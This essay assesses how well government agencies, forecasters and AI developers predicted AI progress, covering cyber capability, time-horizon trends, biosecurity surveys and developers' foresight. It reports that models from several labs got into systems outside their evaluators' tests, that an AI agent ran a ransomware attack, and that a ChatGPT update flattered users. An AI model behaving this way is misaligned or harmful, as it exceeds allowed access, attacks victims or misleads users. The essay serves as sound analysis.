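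For the third judgement, the evidence for the capability is much better than the evidence for its use. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AsiaOne reports that in late October governments and companies worked on urgent updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language on which 70% of websites depend. Yet experts had seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, so the new capability has so far visibly helped people who repair software more than those who attack it.

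A simple average of the four scores would make NCSC's foresight look better than it was. If the first, third and fourth judgements are taken as correct, each scores about 0.02. The average of all four is then 0.04 if the second judgement, on automated attacks, proves right and 0.14 if it proves wrong, both far better than the no-information baseline of 0.25. But in the three easy judgements, NCSC mostly extended trends it thought were already under way in May 2025. Only the judgement on automated attacks gave readers information they could not have got by extending the trend.

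### Whether a fully automated attack has happened

In late June 2026, somebody used an AI agent to carry out a ransomware attack, less than 14 months after the NCSC called such attacks unlikely. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the attacker JADEPUFFER and described the case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agent broke into a server, collected passwords and other credentials, moved to a second system, encrypted a database and destroyed data.

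Sysdig argues that this attack is a turning point because the agent linked the stages together. Attackers had used scripts for years, and AI had already sped up single steps. Here, a model went from the initial break-in to the ransom note and tried again when a step failed. The 2024 assessment would have classed much of this work, especially moving through the network, as something AI could barely help with.

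The case against calling the attack "advanced" is also strong. The agent got in through a publicly known flaw that already had a fix. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, points out in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person was still directing the model, and apparently not a skilled one. The attacker kept no keys to restore the victim's data and gave no bitcoin address for payment, so the attack could destroy data but could hardly earn a ransom. CyberScoop also reports that the agent did not complete every step. Sysdig and Expel both sell security services, so neither is a neutral judge. Sysdig gains attention from a "first", and Expel gains customers by seeming calm and practical.

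The Chinese-linked campaign of 2025 is a better candidate for an advanced attack than the other case, which was nearly automated but crude. However, people still made the campaign's key decisions, so it was not fully automated. On a strict reading, neither attack contradicts NCSC's judgement, which will score 0.09 if no qualifying attack occurs before the period ends.

That reading depends on the word "advanced", which the agency did not define. It also ignores the assessment's next sentence, where NCSC said that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. Walton's observation that the operator looked unskilled makes the attack seem less advanced, but it also suggests that someone without much skill can now run an operation that used to need an expert. Hospital security staff who read the assessment in 2025 would have prepared for skilled attackers with automated help and been less ready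 for an amateur with a capable agent.

The judgement looks even weaker as a prediction about capability. NCSC wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely, and someone can develop an attack without using it on a victim. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range that no model had finished before in three of ten. These results show models carrying out long attacks from start to finish without a skilled person, but they don't show that a model could defeat good defences unaided, because a simulated company is an easier target than a real one with alert staff.

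Models have also reached real systems by accident. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that during the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems outside the tests their evaluators had set, most of them by basic means. These cases are further evidence of automation, but again not of advanced technique. NCSC was probably wrong about how soon the capability would arrive. Whether it was wrong about use depends on how strictly one defines "advanced".

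A change in the speed of progress explains part of the error. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If an attack requires a model that can handle tasks eight times as long as today's, the length must double three times. An official still using the November estimate in February would expect that to take 24 months, ten months longer than the 14 implied by the newer estimate.

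NCSC now describes the change in much stronger terms. On 1 December 2026, four weeks after its annual review, it posted *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh writes that the progress of the most advanced models changes the "risk calculus for all organisations". Any organisation that relied on the word "unlikely" in May 2025 would therefore be wise to redo its risk analysis. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, had similarly warned in June, in its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months.

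### Warnings for the coming months and for 2028

The Australian warning accompanied a joint alert, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published on 22 June 2026. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads expected advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

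Three months later, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but Martin found no comparable rise in attacks and thought it was still unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would be. In early November, attacks still had not risen comparably. The alert was therefore right about defenders' ability to find flaws but early about harm for about its first four months. The agencies could reasonably ask for more time, since "months" has no agreed upper limit.

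It is hard to credit the alert with the fixes, because AI was showing the companies the flaws, which gave them their own reason to act. Defenders of the alert could still argue that it worked, since a fixed flaw is no longer useful to an attacker.

NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The annual review published on 3 November judges two developments "highly likely" over the same period. One is that attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. The other is that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.

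The ransomware judgement could turn out to be wrong, which is a strength, but it may be difficult to score. Ransomware has already hit British infrastructure without any prominent role for AI. In June 2024, for example, an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. AI is therefore the new element in the forecast, but "AI-powered" could mean software that an AI helped to write or software that consults a model while it runs. Under the first meaning, the event may be almost inevitable by 2028, and also hard to confirm, because victims usually can't tell who or what wrote the code. NCSC could settle this by publishing the conditions under which it would count the forecast as wrong.

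The judgement about states is vaguer, because states already use AI in their operations and "routinely" has no threshold. Horne's most urgent warning was of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't a term from the yardstick. It sounds close to "realistic possibility", which means less than an even chance, but few people who heard the speech would have taken it that way.

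Officials at the agency also differ in emphasis about who will benefit. In September Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attack has a clear sign of success, and a failed one does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. He expected attacks to grow as a result. The annual review, six weeks later, concluded that defenders would have the lasting advantage if they invest, because they control the systems and can change them. Both could be right if attackers gain first and defenders catch up, but neither official account says when the advantage would shift, which is the most important detail for anyone deciding how much to spend on defence in 2027.

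### Assessments that could hardly be wrong

NCSC's record looks mixed partly because it made predictions that could turn out wrong, which other official bodies avoided. In October 2023, before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that people misused or failed to control. Nothing short of a complete theory of AI could contradict that conclusion. It is a reason to do more research but gives no guidance on timing.

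The office also wrote five scenarios for 2030. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", capable but narrow systems take over jobs. In "AI 'Wild West'", there are many moderately capable systems, and many people use them, including criminals. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a system may have become too general for anyone to test fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow, and businesses struggle to use the AI they have.

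The five scenarios are hard to prove wrong as a set because they range from disappointing progress to systems beyond human evaluation, but events could still rule out individual ones early. In "AI Disappoints", the best systems of 2030 are only slightly more advanced than the generative AI of 2023. Models that can take over a simulated company network have already passed that level. The scenario also describes businesses having trouble adopting AI and investors losing patience, which could still happen. The office treated capability and adoption as separate uncertainties, and this distinction has proved more useful than any single scenario.

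A companion paper from the same month, on the safety and security risks of generative AI to 2025, did give its forecasts a deadline. The government's analysts expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. They also expected digital harms such as fraud, impersonation, cyberattacks and images of child sexual abuse to be the most likely to appear and to have the most impact by 2025. Either judgement could have proved wrong; a terrorist attack that depended on AI, for instance, would have counted against the second. Events bore both out, as fraud and sexual deepfakes spread widely and nobody documented a physical attack on the same scale. But most of these harms were already visible in 2023, so the paper ranked known dangers correctly and gave little warning of new ones.

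The *International AI Safety Report* is a broader exercise, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations. Its purpose is to summarise evidence, so it is fair to judge it mainly on its accuracy, but readers also use it to plan. The January 2025 edition said that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This describes the disagreement among experts honestly, but only a decline could prove it wrong. The February 2026 edition gave nearly the same range for the period to 2030, saying that progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate.

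The 2025 edition made one projection that could be proved wrong. If trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use about 100 times as much computing power in training as the largest models of 2023. That date is now close, but developers seldom publish the figures needed to check this. The edition's main categories of risk included sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, bias, jobs and privacy, but none on emotional reliance on chatbots. The 2026 edition added a section on human autonomy, which covers companion apps, after the harm had become widely known. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2025 edition than in the three misuse lists, because that edition covered accidents and social effects as well as attacks.

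Even descriptions of current capabilities went out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report's first edition was finished in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on hard problems in programming and science, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about it. The experts began issuing shorter updates in October 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow. In February 2026 they wrote, correctly at the time, that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish, but Sysdig published its account of JADEPUFFER five months later.

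## Whether surveys and forecasting tournaments saw the pace of progress

Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid much of the vagueness of official assessments. The organisers ask many people the same precise questions, record numerical answers and later compare them with the outcomes. Researchers have run several on AI since 2022, and enough outcomes are now known to show how well participants judged the pace of progress.

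### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as good predictions, because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

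By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
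| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each line as a yes-or-no forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, against a no-information baseline of 0.25. But all four results came largely from language models improving faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected, so they are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

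The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

A likely reason for the opposite errors is that the two technologies grow in different ways. A company that wants to make cheaper hydrogen has to raise money, get permits, build a plant and find customers, and any of these steps can cause delays. Forecasters hear about planned plants years before they learn which ones were cancelled. An AI developer can train a better model in months on computers it already has, and the benchmark score improves on the day of release. This explanation fits the results, but two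 climate questions aren't enough to establish it.

Overall, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no subject knowledge, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules. Most reasons for departing from the trend turned out to be wrong.

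Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, because individual errors partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. These results are averages over every subject, but on the AI questions, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

The institute also found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term dangers. A government therefore can't use these scores to decide whose warnings about catastrophe to believe.

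### A biology test that models passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a similar error about a more dangerous ability. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters when AI would reach various levels of skill. Most thought that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving problems in laboratory experiments, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

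Participants had answered only months before AI matched the top team on this test, and most expected it to take at least five years longer than it did. The error also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the top team. Anyone who had planned around the lower figure because the ability seemed distant should have reconsidered within the year.

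The study was more useful as a guide to action. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies had safeguards that users could not easily bypass and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A government could have acted on that comparison without knowing when AI would reach that capability, the approach Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

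### What the expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one early result, from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026.

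Panellists forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours and so made nearly all the progress that the panel expected in eight months.

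The experts' median implies that task length doubles about every seven months, close to the long-run trend in such measurements, but progress had been faster than that for more than a year. The experts were even more cautious about eight-hour tasks, giving even odds that models would manage them at the same reliability by 2030. Doubling every four months from the Mythos result would give eight hours in about October 2026. The superforecasters chose 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts did on this question, unlike in 2022.

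One of the panel's best-known early figures, 23%, comes from a question about what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports it as experts putting "23% odds" on rapid progress by 2030, which is a different claim. If every expert were certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" and the other 77% would choose "moderate", they would all be predicting moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after critics pointed this out, according to a reader's comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

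Question wording also distorts the surveys that the research project AI Impacts has sent to thousands of AI researchers. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022, and 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that the same researchers expected the full automation of human labour only in 2116, 69 years later. Some delay makes sense, because employers would have to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues also report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the exact years deserve little weight.

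Narrower milestones are easier to check. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model by itself and write a song that could pass for a popular musician's. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The website forecast was probably right, and perhaps too cautious. The song is harder to judge because the answer depends on the listener. Nobody officially decides when a survey milestone has been reached, so claims that researchers were years early or late often rest on the claimant's own reading of the wording.

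### Extending the trend instead

A simple trend did so well in the tournament that one might also forecast AI better than people do. Ganguli and colleagues had shown that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but that this trend does not predict what the model will be able to do. At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in abilities themselves. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then recorded which tasks each model could complete. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

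METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls steadily as the logarithm of the task's length rises. This can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours would complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time. This is why the 80% horizons in the expert survey are much shorter than the 50% horizons that METR is best known for.

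The best model's time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled around every 210 days, or seven months, but around every 135 days so far in 2025. The slower trend gives a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, and the faster one gives about 23. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. The recent trend was much more accurate than the long-run one, though the comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks by then.

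Choosing between two trends takes judgement, and people make the same mistakes as in other forecasts. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but models did not reach it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* made the opposite error by predicting that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November.

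Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, revised a trend-based prediction within weeks. In January 2026 she noted that the usual trend implied a time horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours on her forecasting blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). So far the January forecast looks more accurate. But she had warned that METR might be unable to write tasks long enough to measure the true horizon, so a measurement of 27 hours does not prove the higher guess wrong.

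Her worry about measurement was reasonable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests included few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task any one model can handle.

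Models may also improve unevenly while their time horizons double steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. For models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because part of the early trend required little improvement in models, extending it would underestimate how much they had to improve later to keep the same pace.

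A trend in task length also can't predict when an event will happen unless forecasters know what task length the event requires. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when AI would replace a leading company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, which measure the effect more directly but depend heavily on what companies report.

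### Forecasts that ran too fast

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses humans at everything. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions Narayanan and Kapoor had praised for their technical content. Unlike most scenario writers, the group included numbers and dates, and it later graded them. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

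One reason was that coding ability improved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were also much closer together than in the scenario, where the leader was three to nine months ahead. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

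The 65% figure depends on how the group weighted its predictions. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group was also grading its own predictions, and it disclosed an error in one of its original graphs. Coding horizons had advanced at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario. Most of the group's qualitative predictions for 2025 did well, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

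Other forecasters did better over the same year. AI Digest, a non-profit project that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with events:

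| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cyber security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
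| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These participants predicted benchmark scores far more accurately than the 2022 participants did, but their task was easier. They looked only a year ahead, and OpenAI had just announced o3's results, which sharply raised two of the scores. They were also unusually inclined to expect fast progress, but still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

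Forecasters did worse at predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The ratings for cyber security, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks all rose, and the median forecasts had put the chances of that at 60%, 65% and 30% respectively. The average Brier score was 0.26, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. As in the virology study, many participants had not expected models to give useful help to people with little training.

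The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later over 2025, then sharply earlier in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which came five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They now all expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

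In August, the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast would get a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. However, METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold, and a speed-up near the low end of that range would contradict the model much less.

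Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has sped up but thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR's measurements of progress towards automating AI research do not show that such automation would soon produce AI better than humans in every field. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration.

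Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the trend lines don't describe real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their models complete inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. The comparison is imperfect because he had to estimate METR-style horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' tasks are different. But a horizon error of the size ErnestScribbler found would explain only a small part of such a gap.

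No single correction would have fixed all these forecasts. Moving every date earlier, as the 2022 tournament suggested, would have better prepared officials for the virology result, but it would have made the *AI 2027* predictions for coding in 2025 and the predictions for hydrogen in 2024 even less accurate. This is a problem for the listing view, because a dated list needs errors that mostly run in one direction. It is a smaller problem for the measurement view, because the recent trend predicted progress well once evaluators had enough results to see it.

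### What a benchmark forecast leaves out

Models did much worse on the parts of METR's new tests that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically and use the results in training.

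The size of a score improvement can also mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If a model that never made scientific breakthroughs starts making one in every hundred attempts, it gains only one percentage point, but that point matters more than any of the next 99. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly and still know little about how much the model's usefulness has changed.

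In mid-2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a laboratory trial to test how far language models' knowledge of biology translates into practical help. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use the internet and several language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks.

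| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected novices with AI to succeed about five times as often as the novices actually did. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The trial's percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about newer models or skilled users. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters updated their answers, and their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

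The dates experts predicted were too late for the virology score and too early for practical help. A regulator would have thought the danger had arrived if they relied on the score, but might have concluded it was still distant if they relied on the trial. The trial is the better guide to what novices could do in mid-2025 because it measured people's work in a laboratory rather than a model's answers to questions about laboratory work.

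People can also find uses for a model faster than forecasters expect. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the result, but combined revenue was almost double the forecast. Revenue shows that customers found the models worth paying for, but not what they used them for. Even correct forecasts of every benchmark in 2025 would not have shown how many people were turning to AI for emotional support, because that requires data on how people use the models.

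## Whether developers foresaw what their own models would do

AI developers have results from unreleased models and records of how customers use released ones. Outside forecasters lack both, so developers should be best placed to predict what a model will do. Since 2019, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published predictions about how people would use their models, how well the models would score and when the models would become dangerous. The companies predicted average performance well but were poor at predicting uses. Their warnings about danger were mostly right, but usually came only weeks or months ahead.

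### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI expected people to misuse the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. Participants in the London crime workshop heard about this supposedly dangerous model while they were rating AI-written fake news.

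OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that it might reconsider releasing the largest model (1.5 billion parameters) if people used the third (774 million) maliciously.

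By November OpenAI had evidence to compare with its warning. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism.

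OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts, and one post in 100 was machine-written, about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

OpenAI was therefore right about the capability. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat.

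Staged release might have prevented the misuse OpenAI warned of, but the evidence for that is weak. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, and no wave of machine-written fake news followed. More likely, GPT-2's text was too unreliable to be worth using. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more coherent, and propagandists did later adopt AI text, so the warning was correct about later language models, though not about GPT-2.

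OpenAI's announcement had also listed beneficial uses, including writing assistants and better dialogue agents. That list describes ChatGPT fairly well, 45 months before its release, but OpenAI did not indicate when such a product would arrive or how many people would want it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. The company now prefers what it calls iterative deployment, which comes close to giving up on predicting how models will be used. It releases a model, watches what people do with it and applies the lessons to the next one.

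### What OpenAI learned from its customers

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Customers used the model through OpenAI's own interface, so the company could see misuse and stop it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares what OpenAI had feared with what it had found after 21 months.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations and about people using its programming model, Codex, to write malicious software. It had designed its rules and detection systems around those dangers. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and it had thought of others but had not expected them to be so common.

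A wrong prediction could also lead to an ineffective safeguard. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 would produce. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that make misleading material look popular could be the greater risk.

OpenAI published no counts for each kind of misuse, and professional propagandists are probably harder to catch than people selling fake cures, so influence operations may have been more common than they appeared from the company's records. The comparison is still strong evidence that developers were poor at foreseeing how their models would be used, because OpenAI was admitting its own errors and had better data than anyone else.

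OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and staff told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that its popularity had surprised them.

OpenAI did better at foreseeing emotional reliance, the harm that the three misuse lists had missed. In August 2024 it named this risk in GPT-4o's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and dangers. Staff had noticed early testers talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The warning came a year before the parents of the 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

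In April 2025, however, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. It later said its pre-release checks had not specifically tested for flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the scores and user ratings looked good, so OpenAI went ahead. It also admitted it had not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had named the risk eight months earlier but had not turned it into a test that could stop a release.

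### Predicting scores before training

Developers are much better at predicting performance. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it had forecast results for GPT-4, then its most capable model, from far smaller ones. It first predicted the loss on a body of computer code that it had kept out of the training data. The formula was the power law that Ganguli and colleagues had described, with one more constant:

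*L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is again computing power and *c* is the error that would remain however much of it the developer used. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched closely.

A low loss on code does not show whether a model can write a program that works, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would follow a power law, falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computing power. For example, if each tenfold increase halved −log(pass rate), a pass rate of 10% on a problem would rise to 32%, then 56%, then 75%.

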